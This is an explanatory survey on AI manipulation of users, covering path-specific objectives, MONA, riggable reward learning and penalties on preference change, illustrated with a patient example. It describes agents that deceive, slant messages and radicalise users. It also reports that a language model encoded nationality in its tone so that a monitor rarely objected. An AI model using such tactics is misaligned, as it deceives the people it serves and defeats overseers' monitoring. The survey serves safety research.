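| Deception in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* | Yes, if the defendant is innocent | The judge acts as if she had observed guilt |
| Deception in *AI Deception* | No | He and the judge both think guilt is 50% likely |
| Awareness | No | She already knows how he chose the evidence |
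| Reasons | No | Her belief depends on the facts, through Bayes' rule |
| Infiltration | No | She learns the result through her senses |
| Manipulation in *Alignment of Language Agents* | Probably not | He benefits, but her estimate is not faulty and he puts no pressure on her |

The one failure seems to result from how *Honesty Is the Best Policy* defines belief. Because the judge convicts, and would have acquitted had she observed innocence, she counts as believing that the defendant is guilty, even though she thinks guilt and innocence are equally likely. The target in the attack game is in the same position, since it knows the signaller's policy and correctly puts the chance of a strong opponent at 90%. A definition that used the judge's actual probability would clear the prosecutor, but it would require a way to measure a system's internal probabilities.

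It isn't obvious whether the prosecutor manipulates the judge. On one view he doesn't, because he gives her real evidence, conceals nothing, and she would be foolish to ignore it. On the other view he does, because he has arranged what she can learn so that she does what he wants, and her verdicts are no more accurate as a result. Without any investigation she would wrongly acquit 30 of 100 defendants, and with his she wrongly convicts 30.

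The same thing could happen to the patient. Suppose 75% of patients are certain to survive the operation and the rest are certain to die, and she knows this. A clinic rewards her assistant for every acceptance, and the assistant chooses which diagnostic test she takes. If the test gives the result "suitable" for every patient who would survive and for just under three quarters of those who would die, a patient with that result can correctly conclude that her chance of survival is slightly above 80%. She accepts, as do all the patients who get that result, nearly 94% of the total. The average outcome across all patients is barely better than the 80 they would get by declining. With a fully accurate test, it would have been 95.

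The assistant could explain this to her in advance and she would still accept, because a chance slightly above 80% makes the operation worth having. She would complain that the assistant could have chosen a better test. A causal model can show that the better test was available and worth 15 points more to her. Most people would blame an assistant that was supposed to be working for her, but would be less sure about blaming a prosecutor, who had never claimed to be on the judge's side.

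## Training an agent that does not aim at the principal's mind

The tests so far try to decide whether an influence is acceptable. A developer could avoid that question by training the assistant so that it gains nothing from changing the patient's mind. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes how to do this by changing the score that an agent learns to maximise, so that effects passing through chosen parts of the world no longer count towards it.

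### Delicate states

The method is meant for parts of the environment that Farquhar and colleagues call delicate. A delicate state is *subtle* (hard to write a reward for) and *manipulable* (easily made worse by deliberate action). Political beliefs might be an example. A designer who rewarded a news app for giving its readers the right opinions would have to decide which opinions are right, and it may be unethical to build any ranking of opinions into software.

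Some states are subtle for other reasons. Rewarding an agent for moving a market price might be illegal. If the state is the machinery that delivers the reward, an agent could alter it and so escape the penalty for doing so. People may also have divided responsibilities on purpose, as when judges apply the law and ignore the political consequences.

Removing an agent's incentive to control a delicate state makes the agent safe only if the state is also *stable*, meaning that side effects of actions aimed at something else are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but stays shut if you fumble with it or even use it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves and face influence from many directions.

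### Scoring an action as if her mind had not changed

The score takes three steps to calculate:

1. Choose a default action $\bar a$, such as saying nothing.
2. Work out what the delicate state $Z$ would have been under the default. Call this $Z_{\bar a}$.
3. Score each possible action $a$ with the delicate state set to $Z_{\bar a}$, while everything else responds to $a$ as usual.

$$\text{score}(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[U_{a,\,Z = Z_{\bar a}}\big]$$

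This is a path-specific objective. It uses the same kind of nested counterfactual as the definition of an instrumental control incentive, but always gives the variable the value it would have under the default action, so the agent's effect on the variable doesn't count toward the score. The official definition also subtracts the default action's score, which is the same for every action the agent could take and so doesn't affect which one is best. If the agent acts several times, the calculation assumes its later decisions follow the policy it expects to use.

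Proposition 1 in the paper shows that an agent with this score has no instrumental control incentive over the delicate state. The proof divides the environment into a delicate part and a "robust" part, both of which change over time. Using the new score amounts to deleting the arrows that run to the delicate state from the agent's actions and from the robust state. The arrows from the robust state must be deleted because the agent could otherwise influence the delicate state indirectly. With both sets deleted, no directed path runs from the decision through the delicate state to the utility, so the agent cannot have this incentive.

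The graph in this proof differs from the real world, where the agent's actions still affect the person. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* therefore describes the approach as hiding an incentive from a system, which optimises as if its outputs didn't influence certain parts of the user's state.

As a result, the agent is indifferent to the delicate state and tries neither to change it nor to preserve it. In their post on reward hacking, Ward, Everitt and colleagues contrast this with penalising an agent for changing a user's preferences, an approach that *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) develops. An agent penalised for change may try to stop the user from developing new interests.

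### Barging past someone on a path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of only 1, because the ice cream has melted by the time the agent arrives. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it. The agent can push that person into the river and then take the short path.

An ordinary agent barges the person out of the way and earns 10. For the path-specific agent, Farquhar and colleagues treated the person's position as delicate and fixed it at "on the path" when scoring actions. The short way then stays blocked in the calculation even if the agent barges, so it goes the long way and earns 1.

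The lower reward is intended, because the reward function left out something the designers cared about. Farquhar and colleagues also scored both agents with a corrected reward, which deducts 11 for barging. The ordinary agent scored −1 and the path-specific agent scored 1, although the path-specific agent was not trained on the corrected reward.

In another version, the agent takes a random action a tenth of the time, so it sometimes knocks the person into the river by accident. When that happens, it takes the short way, which is now clear. Its average reward is 1.43 by the ordinary measure and 0.9 by the corrected one. Farquhar and colleagues think this behavior is often what designers would want, because the agent adapts to its circumstances without using the person as a means. But the agent also has no incentive to make such accidents less likely.

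### Recommending to a frozen user

Designers have to choose a value for the delicate state. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating the state under a trusted policy, applying a rule for how it tends to change by itself, or fixing it at its starting value. Whichever method designers use, the value must not depend on anything the agent's action affects, or the incentive to influence the state comes back.

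An earlier proposal is the special case in which the state is fixed at its starting value. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues suggested training a separate model of what a user likes and rewarding a recommender for the clicks that model predicts, instead of the user's actual clicks. Because this frozen preference model does not change with the user's opinions, the recommender gains nothing by making them more extreme. It still gains by finding posts that suit the user's original tastes.

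Everitt and colleagues add that the model must predict what the *original* user would click on. If it learned from people whose opinions earlier posts had already changed, its predictions would include the effects of those changes. They suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw that post on its own. This would probably be expensive, since most of the clicks a platform records come from people who have long been reading its recommendations.

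Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulated recommender system from earlier work by David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike. The simulation has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Small neural networks choose which articles to show and receive a reward of 1 for every click. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often, and all users become slightly more interested in the topics they see. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful networks replace the least successful. A network can therefore do well by making its users more predictable.

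In this experiment, Farquhar and colleagues treated the users' preferences as the delicate state. They left out users' loyalty because they assumed that it is fine for a system to earn loyalty by giving good recommendations. They used the path-specific score to decide which networks to copy, and ran each version of the simulation with 100 random seeds.

All three ways of filling in the preferences slowed the drift in what users liked. Simulating a default policy, which here recommended articles at random, worked slightly better than the other two. The accuracy of the recommendations and the change in loyalty were about the same as without the method. Training took less than 15% longer.

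But the users' preferences still drifted. They drifted somewhat even when the articles were chosen at random, because these users come to like whatever they see. Accurate recommendations increase the drift because they show users the same topics more often. Removing the incentive did not fully protect the preferences because they are not stable in this simulation.

These results can't show how much real recommenders change people, because the simulation assumes that seeing a topic increases interest in it. It is also unclear how much drift would have been acceptable. Farquhar and colleagues could check the agent against a corrected reward in the barging example, but not here, because they did not know how the users' preferences ought to develop.

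### What happens to the patient

If her assistant stays silent, the patient puts her chance of surviving the operation at 75% and declines it. Suppose a developer treats her belief as delicate and makes silence the default. The assistant then scores each message as if she would still put her chance at 75% after reading it. In this calculation she always declines, so every message scores 80.

| Message | Worth to her | Score with her belief held at 75% | The same, if the figures take 1 point of effort to read |
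|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Figures both ways, with source | 90 | 80 | 79 |
| Slanted message | 90 | 80 | 80 |

The assistant no longer has a reason to mislead her, but it has no reason to inform her either. If the figures take any effort to read, it has a reason not to send them. It is also indifferent between silence and the slanted message, so it might still send the slanted message.

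Indifference can even remove protection she had before. Suppose her true chance of survival is 60%. An assistant with her utility function and the ordinary score would leave her alone, since accepting would lower her expected utility by 20. The path-specific assistant scores 80 whether it stays silent or slants, so it has no reason not to slant.

Changing the default doesn't solve the problem. If the default is to give her the honest figures, her belief stays at 88% in the calculation and she always accepts. When her true chance is 90%, every message scores 90 before costs. The assistant can therefore stay silent and still get the full score, while the real patient goes on believing 75% and declines.

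The method is more useful when the assistant has the wrong goals. If a clinic pays it for every patient who accepts, the ordinary score gives it a reason to send the slanted message. Scoring it with the patient's belief held fixed removes that reason.

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, found the same pattern in two small games. In the game where a weak player defends in order to look strong, they trained this player as if its move had no effect on the opponent's decision to attack. The player then chose based only on its preference between the moves themselves, so it retreated when it was weak and stopped deceiving its opponent.

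In the other game, the signaller sees a number from 0 to 2 and sends a message to a player who has to bet on the number. The signaller usually does well when the bet is correct, but one time in ten it would gain more from a particular wrong bet. The ordinary agent learned to report honestly most of the time and to lie when it would gain from doing so. The path-specific agent learned nothing, because it could get a reward only by influencing the other player, and its training ignored that influence.

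Sahbane and colleagues compared this with *shielding*, in which a monitor checks each new policy during training and rejects it if it is deceptive. Shielding led to the best honest policy in both games. But the monitor needs a definition of deception, and they used the one from *Honesty Is the Best Policy*. That definition does not count the slanted message as deceptive when the patient's true chance is 90%, so the shield would let the message through. The monitor also needs a safe policy to start from, and in these games it checked every possible situation, which might be infeasible in a realistic setting.

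Path-specific objectives therefore suit systems that can do their job without changing anyone's mind. A recommender can look for posts that match a user's existing tastes, and an assistant that books appointments can find a convenient time. But a score that held pupils' knowledge fixed would not reward a maths tutor for teaching them.

Some people also want a system to aim at their preferences. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that stopping recommenders from shaping preferences is undesirable, because users often consent to the change. For example, someone might join a music service because she wants to learn to like jazz.

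### Deciding which parts of her mind are delicate

A developer could respond by protecting only part of the patient's mind. This is a natural idea, but the result depends on which part.

Suppose that only her estimate of survival is delicate. The assistant can still send the guilt trip about her children being heartbroken, which makes declining feel worse without changing her estimate. She therefore accepts even when the calculation holds her belief at 75%, so the guilt trip scores 90 and every other message scores 80. Protecting only her estimate gives an assistant that was previously indifferent between messages a reason to send the guilt trip.

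So the developer adds her feelings to the delicate state and removes her beliefs about the survival figures from it. The calculation now fixes how safe and guilty she feels but lets those beliefs change. If the honest figures work by informing her and the slanted message works mostly by making her feel safe, the honest figures score 90 and the slanted message about 80. This is the first version of the method that gives the right answer in her case.

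However, as with any finer graph, the developer had to decide beforehand which route was acceptable. The score also doesn't penalize any influence that travels along the open route. If the assistant falsely told her that 99 in 100 patients survive, she would accept, and this would score 90 too. Ruling out such falsehoods requires an additional test for truth.

It may also be impossible to divide a mind this way. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* points out that a causal influence diagram needs separate nodes for a person's preferences and beliefs, while an AI system may not represent them separately. The patient's fear might be partly a response to the figures and partly a reason she misremembers them. Farquhar and colleagues themselves say that choosing what to treat as delicate is a complicated ethical decision.

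### Influence as a side effect

Even if the developer chooses the right parts, the assistant will still influence them, which is harmless only if they are stable. Farquhar and colleagues say that a single example can show that a state is unstable, but that proving stability is an open problem. How stable a state is remains an empirical question and a matter of degree. The patient's belief isn't very stable, since almost anything her assistant says about the operation will change it.

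Some side effects are also systematic. Farquhar and colleagues cite Armstrong and Gorman's point that an agent with no incentive to influence a delicate state may still influence it systematically when the state and the utility carry information about each other. For example, the articles a user would find most interesting today might also be the ones that would radicalise them. A recommender that aims only to interest the user would then radicalise them as reliably as one that aims to radicalise them.

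The same could happen to the patient. Suppose her assistant earns a reward for every minute she spends reading, and stories of recovery hold her attention whatever she believes about her chances. Holding her belief at 75% doesn't change how long she reads, so the stories still score best. Her belief ends up at 97%, although the assistant had no incentive to change it. Ward, Everitt and colleagues similarly acknowledge that path-specific objectives don't help with echo chambers, and suggest combining them with other methods.

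### Estimating a mind that nobody has observed

Calculating the score requires predicting what would happen if the agent acted but the delicate state stayed at its default. For the patient, this means predicting what she would do if she had read the slanted message but her confidence had stayed at 75%. The available data may contain no such patients, because everyone who read the message became more confident.

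A model trained on this data could learn either that patients accept because they believe the operation is safe or that they accept because they have read the stories. Both explanations fit the data equally well. If it learns the second, it will predict that the patient accepts even with her belief held at 75%, and the slanted message will score 90 again. The assistant would then behave exactly as if it had an incentive to influence her belief, even though the graph shows none.

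Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't identify the path-specific effects their method needs, except for effects over a single time step. Suppose the assistant's message leads the patient to phone the hospital. The call gets her an earlier appointment, which should count towards the score, and also reassures her, which shouldn't. To calculate the score, one has to know what would happen if her appointment were as it would be with the call, but her belief were as it would be without it. No experiment on a real patient could create that situation.

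We can calculate such effects in a simulation, or by making further assumptions about how the variables are related. Farquhar and colleagues point out that an inaccurate estimate still removes the formal incentive, as long as the value filled in for the delicate state doesn't depend on the agent's action. But the example of the patient who reads the stories shows that removing the formal incentive may not be enough.

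The developer also has to know the causal graph and observe at least part of the delicate state, which is difficult to do when that state is a person's beliefs. *Discovering Agents* (2022) proves that a procedure can recover the correct graph from experiments that change how the variables respond to one another. But the proof requires strong assumptions, including that the experimenter can change the mechanism behind every variable. Somebody also has to choose the variables first.

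### From path-specific objectives to short-sighted training

Some later work achieves a similar indifference by changing how users give feedback. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) describes a hypothetical assistant that interacts with the same users repeatedly. If it learns to maximise their total satisfaction, it may push them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action separately, a later change in their preferences doesn't affect the reward for the action that caused it. The assistant can still change their preferences, but training doesn't favour actions for having that effect.

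*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose each action to increase all the rewards that follow. MONA rewards each action only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be later. The overseer must judge by what seems good in advance, not by what actually happens.

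MONA is better described as related to path-specific objectives than as derived from them. Sebastian Farquhar is the first author of both papers, and both use causal influence diagrams to show which incentives an agent has. MONA's main theorem says that its agent has no control incentive over any state or reward after the current step, whereas an ordinary agent has one over all of them. But MONA removes these incentives whether or not a state is part of someone's mind, and it doesn't calculate path-specific effects or identify delicate states. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues cite the 2022 paper among earlier analyses of incentives, and compare their approach to decoupled approval, in which an agent gets feedback on a different action from the one it takes. They also describe the frozen preference model as a special case of MONA, so it is a special case of both methods.

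One of their experiments involves something very like a slanted message. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, had to rewrite a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it based on the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In this invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

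With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but when the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it said that the same income and expenses left her with "very little disposable income". The monitor hardly ever objected, and the model's decisions were more accurate than they could have been without using nationality. The model trained with MONA was about as accurate as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality had no effect on its decisions.

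The slant came back when the researchers based approval on a frozen model's loan decision instead of an overseer's judgment of the rewritten application. The model in training then learned to steer the frozen model with the tone of its summary. It seems that an agent will learn to slant its writing if its reward depends on the reader's decision, even when the reader is a different system.

MONA doesn't remove incentives that operate within a single step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues say that it cannot stop a chatbot from telling users what they want to hear, and that an agent still has an incentive to make its overseer think well of an action. MONA can also prevent an agent from finding good strategies that humans don't understand. They thought the risks from the systems of early 2025 were still limited, so they did not recommend MONA for those systems and presented it as preparation for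 more capable ones.

MONA's effect on the patient would depend on who gives the approval. If she rates each message as soon as she has read it, the assistant has a reason to send whatever pleases or reassures her. If her doctor rates each message before anyone knows what she will decide, the assistant gains nothing from getting her to accept. Unlike the path-specific assistant, it could still have a reason to inform her, because the doctor might approve of the honest figures and disapprove of the slanted message. But this works only if the doctor can tell them apart.

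## Judging influence when the principal's values change

A doctor who rates the assistant's messages can check them against the true survival rate, but has no comparable standard when a message changes what the patient wants.

Suppose the patient has read the honest figures and plans to accept the operation, which is worth 90 to her, while declining it is worth 80. Her assistant then asks what she wants the coming years to be like. She thinks about this for a few days and finds that she cares less about a long life than about the next few summers, which the operation and the recovery would spoil. She now rates the operation at 60 and declining at 85, so she declines. Her choice is 10 points worse than accepting by her old values and 25 points better by her new ones.

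The assistant could instead have asked whether she really wanted to spend her last good years in hospital corridors. This slanted question might leave her with the same ratings and choice.

No fact determines how much a summer at home should be worth to her. Her ratings would normally be the measure of whether the assistant had helped her, but the assistant has changed them.

Some changes in values rest on facts. If the patient rated the operation at 60 because she thought recovery took a year, and it really takes six weeks, a truth test would catch the mistake. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) mention their earlier finding that students' preferences about education can depend on inaccurate folk theories and change when someone corrects them. But the patient may have every fact right and still come to want something different.

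### Agents that steer what they learn

An agent that has to learn what someone wants may do better if it can change the answer. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn a reward function while they are already acting on it. Their running example is a child who asks a parent which career to aim for. Becoming a banker is worth 10 by the banker's reward function, and becoming a doctor is worth 1 by the doctor's. Whichever parent the child asks first settles which function counts. The child's power over the answer depends on the parents:

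- *The parents agree, and the child doesn't know on what.* Asking either parent only reveals a fact, so the child cannot influence the process.
- *The mother would say banker and the father doctor, and the child knows this.* The child chooses the career by choosing whom to ask. The process is riggable.
- *Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other.* Asking the mother makes "banker" no more likely than asking the father, so the child cannot rig the process. But if the parents happen to disagree, the career still depends on whom the child asked.

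Formally, a learning process gives a probability to each reward function $R$ after a full history $h$ of actions and observations. It is uninfluenceable if there is a rule that gives the probability of $R$ from the environment $\mu$ alone, such that

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

The agent's actions then matter only as a way of finding out which environment it is in. Unriggability is a weaker condition, which requires only that the reward function the agent expects to learn, averaged over possible outcomes, is the same whatever policy it follows.

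The weaker condition, unriggability, still lets an agent gain by changing its reward. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent about to play chess, with a coin toss deciding whether it plays white or black. It is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards without swapping the sides, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Each reward still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent gains by swapping, because losing is much easier than winning.

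A riggable process can even lead an agent to choose an option that is worse by every reward function it is considering. Suppose that asking the mother costs the child 1 point whatever the career. Asking the father is then better by both reward functions, but the child still asks the mother, because 9 points as a banker beat 1 point as a doctor. An agent can also avoid learning which reward function is right. In one small simulation, both parents would have said "doctor", but an agent that asked neither still counted as undecided and could credit itself with half of the banker's reward, so it went straight for that reward. It scored 4.9 by its own measure and −0.1 by the doctor's reward function.

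The patient's assistant could refuse to learn in the same way. If it judges outcomes by whatever values she ends up with, leaving her alone is worth 90 and asking the question is worth 85, so it has a reason never to ask. If the question would instead lead her to rate life at home at 95, it has a reason to ask, and just as much reason to use a slanted prompt with the same effect.

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. In their example, the designers tell the agent to maximise the reward that someone *would have* written in an envelope in an hour's time, had nobody turned the agent on. The agent can still write its own note, but it learns nothing from doing so about what would otherwise have been there. In the patient's case, the method judges both prompts by her old values, so both lose 10 points. This protects her from the slanted prompt, but it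 also gives her assistant a reason not to help her think. The method also needs a lot of preparation, because a process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable.

Perhaps the honest question only showed her what she had valued all along. We could check this by considering how she would respond to other prompts. If a neutral question, a prompt slanted against the operation and a prompt slanted towards it would all leave her at 60 and 85, the assistant cannot steer her. If they would lead her to opposite values, it can choose her values by choosing the prompt. This is a useful test of how steerable she is, but it gives one result for all the prompts together, so if she is steerable, the neutral question fails along with the slanted ones.

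### Eight ways to count changing values

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a person several reward functions, whereas Armstrong's agents look for one. Its model extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step, in which each action earns a reward and may change the state of the world. The extended model adds a cognitive state $\theta$, which covers anything in the person that affects how she evaluates things, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the agent's actions can change $\theta$ as well as the world.

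The model can evaluate any step with any of these reward functions, so it can assess the life the patient later chooses by her earlier values. A situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal by every reward function she could come to have. Her case is normatively ambiguous because leaving her alone is best by her old values and prompting her is best by her new ones.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates doing nothing at 10 and seeing the theories at −100. Seeing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, who rates doing nothing at −100 and seeing the theories at 100. Suppose each step is scored by the values Bob holds at that step. Over two steps, showing him the theories each time scores −100 + 100 = 0, compared with 20 for doing nothing. Over three steps it scores 100, compared with 30, so a system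 that plans three steps ahead converts him.

Planning less far ahead does not remove every incentive to manipulate users. Clickbait gets attention now but makes users trust a recommender less later, so it can benefit only a short-sighted system.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, which differ in whose values they use to judge the agent. The last column below applies each notion to the patient, assuming that if nobody prompts her, she will keep her old values and accept the operation.

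| Notion | Values that judge each step | Main fault | Should the assistant prompt her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she holds at that step | Converts Bob | No (85 against 90) |
| Final reward | Those she holds at the end | Converts Bob even if there is only one step | No (85 against 90) |
| Initial reward | Those she started with | Locks them in, or serves them at her later expense | No (80 against 90) |
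| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the system | Cannot improve on them, and can still cause unwanted influence | No (80 against 90) |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she holds, which must develop as they would have without the system | Often permits only inaction | No |
| Myopic reward | Those she holds now, for the next step only | Permits clickbait, and makes the system less capable | Makes no difference |
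| Privileged reward | One set that somebody picks | Somebody has to pick it | Yes by her new values, no by her old ones |
| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have | Often permits only inaction | No |

The initial reward can be unsafe, even though an agent that ignores later values seems to have no reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues give an example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man named Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that follows his initial values encourages him until he becomes one. He then hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him.

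Their own proposal, ParetoUD, considers only policies that are unambiguously desirable (the "UD"), meaning that every reward function the person could come to have rates them at least as highly as doing nothing. Among these, the agent looks for a policy that cannot be improved according to one reward function without becoming worse according to another. This avoids having to say which influence is legitimate, and it allows changes that a person would welcome both before and after. But the patient's old values rate prompting her 10 points below inaction, so ParetoUD rules it out.

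Under six of the eight notions, the assistant should leave her alone. It asks the question only if its designer has already picked her new values, and it would then be just as willing to use the slanted prompt. The answers also depend on the numbers. If she came to rate declining at 95, the real-time and final rewards would favour prompting her, by either method. These comparisons also assume that a point means the same before and after her values change, which is a large assumption.

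The model does let her rate the prompts themselves as well as their results. But her protection would then depend on how much she dislikes slanted prompts, as it did with the assistant that shared her utility function.

Some current training methods resemble the riskier notions. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximise engagement over time are closest to the real-time reward. Language models often learn from people's comparisons of finished answers. This is closer to the final reward, because people rate an answer after it has already affected them. This may help explain why such models flatter their users.

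### Two cases with the same numbers

Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which gives her energy, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When she is tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once she has energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her, even at times when she will be tired again.

Diana's case has the same rewards as Bob's (10, −100, −100 and 100), and the same rules for how actions change the person. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would not want the recommender to convert Bob. Carroll and colleagues conclude that even if there is a right way to behave in each case, the structure of the model may not be enough to identify it. (They acknowledge that nudging Diana could be paternalistic.)

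Bob and Diana share the rules and the rewards as well as the graph, so a test that uses only these must give the same result for both.

One objection is that the model leaves out a relevant variable. This seems right for Bob, since conspiracy theories are usually false and a variable for whether his beliefs are true would probably distinguish his case from Diana's. Carroll and colleagues reply that designers will rarely include everything that matters, especially in a system as open-ended as a social media feed. The patient's two prompts are harder to distinguish by adding a variable for truth, since neither contains anything false.

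### Penalties for changing someone

If nobody can say which changes are good, a developer might discourage large changes of any kind. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, also led by Micah Carroll, describes a way to do this. The developer trains a model on past interactions and uses it to predict how people's preferences would change under a new recommender. The developer then compares the predicted change with "safe shifts", or changes that seem unlikely to cause much harm.

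One candidate for a safe shift is no change at all. Another is the natural course of someone's preferences, ideally defined as how they would develop if the person could take in all the available content and choose freely. Nobody has data on such people, so the paper instead uses the preferences people would develop under random recommendations.

The penalised recommender gets three scores for each item a user picks, which measure how well the item suits the user's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. An item that appeals to users only after the system has changed them therefore scores badly.

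The paper tested this on simulated users, who were more predictable if they had certain preferences. An ordinary recommender that planned ahead drove nearly all of them towards one such spot. The penalised version kept them much closer to both safe shifts:

| How well the recommendations suited | Ordinary recommender | Penalised recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Users' current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
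| Their original preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Their natural preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The paper calls the drop in engagement slight, but it is about 30%. The gains in the other two rows are expected, since the training rewarded them. The researchers built the simulation so that a recommender would gain by changing people. So the results show that the penalty can work when that incentive exists, but not how strong the incentive is on real platforms.

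The paper itself warns that a system penalised only for departures from someone's original preferences would try to keep those preferences static. A variant of the cooking game *Overcooked* in Carroll and colleagues shows how this could happen even without an explicit penalty. A human and a robot make soup together. The human likes delivering soup and has no interest in handling onions, but people in this game come to enjoy whatever they do. If the robot judges everything by her original preferences, it has a reason to stop her from picking up an onion, even when picking it up would help the team, because she might get to like it.

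A robot that uses her current preferences has the opposite incentive, to get her to like onions. Each soup needs three onions, so she has more to enjoy if she likes them, and the robot may block the plates until she gives up and starts on the onions. A robot with a path-specific objective would avoid both incentives if it also predicted her later moves as though her tastes had not changed.

Measuring departures from the natural course is more lenient, because it allows changes that would have happened anyway. But it can still give the agent a reason to undo changes it caused. Suppose the patient's assistant makes a chance remark that gets her interested in painting, which she would never otherwise have tried. The assistant would be penalized for as long as the interest lasted, so it would have a reason to talk her out of it.

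### What the baseline decides

All these penalties need a baseline, and Carroll and colleagues use inaction. They say a system influences someone's reward function if the function's probable course differs from what it would have been had the system done nothing. By this definition, both of the patient's prompts count as influence.

Suppose a teacher gets a student to love maths, which she would never have cared about if left alone. A flatterer tells the same student that her dull poems are brilliant, until she cares about little except praise. Both have changed her values from what they would have been, perhaps by the same amount. A penalty for departing from inaction would then discourage the teacher as much as the flatterer.

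Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right baseline depends on context, and that in education it might be a human tutor. This gives a better result, since it penalizes an AI system that flatters but not one that teaches as a good tutor would. But humans also flatter, and whoever chose the tutor as the baseline already thought that tutoring was a legitimate way to change a student.

An inaction baseline requires no such opinion if we use it only to identify which changes the system caused. Penalizing departures from it adds the assumption that departures are suspect and that whatever would have happened anyway is fine, which can give odd verdicts. If the patient's daughter would have asked her the same question the next day, the assistant's question hardly changes anything and incurs little penalty. If the patient lives alone, the penalty is large. Worse, if an insurer's leaflet would have frightened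 her out of the operation anyway, the slanted prompt incurs almost no penalty, though nobody would think the leaflet excuses it.

Inaction can also be a bad standard. Kanwal and Tran concede that it is not enough when someone is already on a course that involves addiction, discrimination or violence. It is also not always clear what inaction would be. A recommender has to show something, and a simulation by Farquhar and colleagues showed that even random recommendations change people. Carroll and colleagues accept this difficulty and say that designers should be more cautious about influence when inaction is hard to define.

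A penalty makes judgments of legitimacy depend heavily, though not entirely, on the choice of baseline. The penalty distinguishes the teacher from the flatterer only if the baseline already includes something like a teacher.

### Capping the total and the speed

Kanwal and Tran think that influence on people's preferences is unavoidable and often good, so they propose to limit it instead of removing it. Let $\theta_t$ be the person's preferences at time $t$, $\pi$ the system's policy and $\pi_0$ the baseline policy. The influence at time $t$ is the distance between her average preferences under the two policies:

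$$\Delta_t = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big).$$

The system must satisfy two limits, a budget $B$ for the total and a cap $\delta_{\max}$ at each step:

$$\sum_{t} \Delta_t \le B \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta_t \le \delta_{\max} \ \text{ for all } t.$$

Suppose the baseline is that the patient keeps her old ratings, and we measure distance by adding up how far each rating moves. The honest question lowers her rating of the operation from 90 to 60 and raises her rating of declining from 80 to 85, a total of 35 points. The slanted prompt moves her ratings by the same 35 points. A cap of 20 at each step rules out both prompts, and a cap of 40 allows both if the budget is large enough.

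Small changes can matter more than large ones. A slanted prompt that left the operation at 90 but raised declining from 80 to 91 would move her by only 11 points, yet it would change her decision. A cap of 20 points would therefore allow this manipulation and forbid the honest question.

The budget also depends on how long a change lasts, because it adds up the gap at every step. A student who discovers maths at ten and loves it for the rest of her schooling uses far more of the budget than one who has a brief craze for something worthless, which seems the wrong way round for a system meant to teach.

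Kanwal and Tran intend the limit at each step to control how quickly preferences change, but the formula caps the size of the gap at each moment, not the speed at which it opens. With a cap of 20, the assistant could move the patient 20 points in an afternoon. Capping the increase in the gap from one step to the next would fix this.

Averaging can also hide influence. An assistant that was equally likely to push her preferences 30 points in either direction would leave their average unchanged, so it would seem to have no influence. The definition in Carroll and colleagues would detect this influence because it compares the probabilities of the different courses her values could take, not only the averages.

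Caps are still useful. A cap would stop an assistant from completely changing someone's values, whatever its methods, and developers could apply one without agreeing on what manipulation is. A limit that actually slowed the change would also give the patient and her family time to notice it. But a cap applies only to the amount of influence, so it can distinguish the teacher from the flatterer only if they differ in that amount or if the baseline already distinguishes them.

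Kanwal and Tran combine caps with constraints on the kind of influence. Their paper is a sketch without experiments and does not specify the budget, the distance measure or the baseline. One constraint forbids the system from increasing the factual errors on which someone's preferences depend. This would rule out much of what happens to Bob, but neither of the patient's prompts has to involve an error. Another requires that the person not be too dissatisfied when she looks back on the outcome, but the slanted prompt could satisfy this by changing how she judges it.

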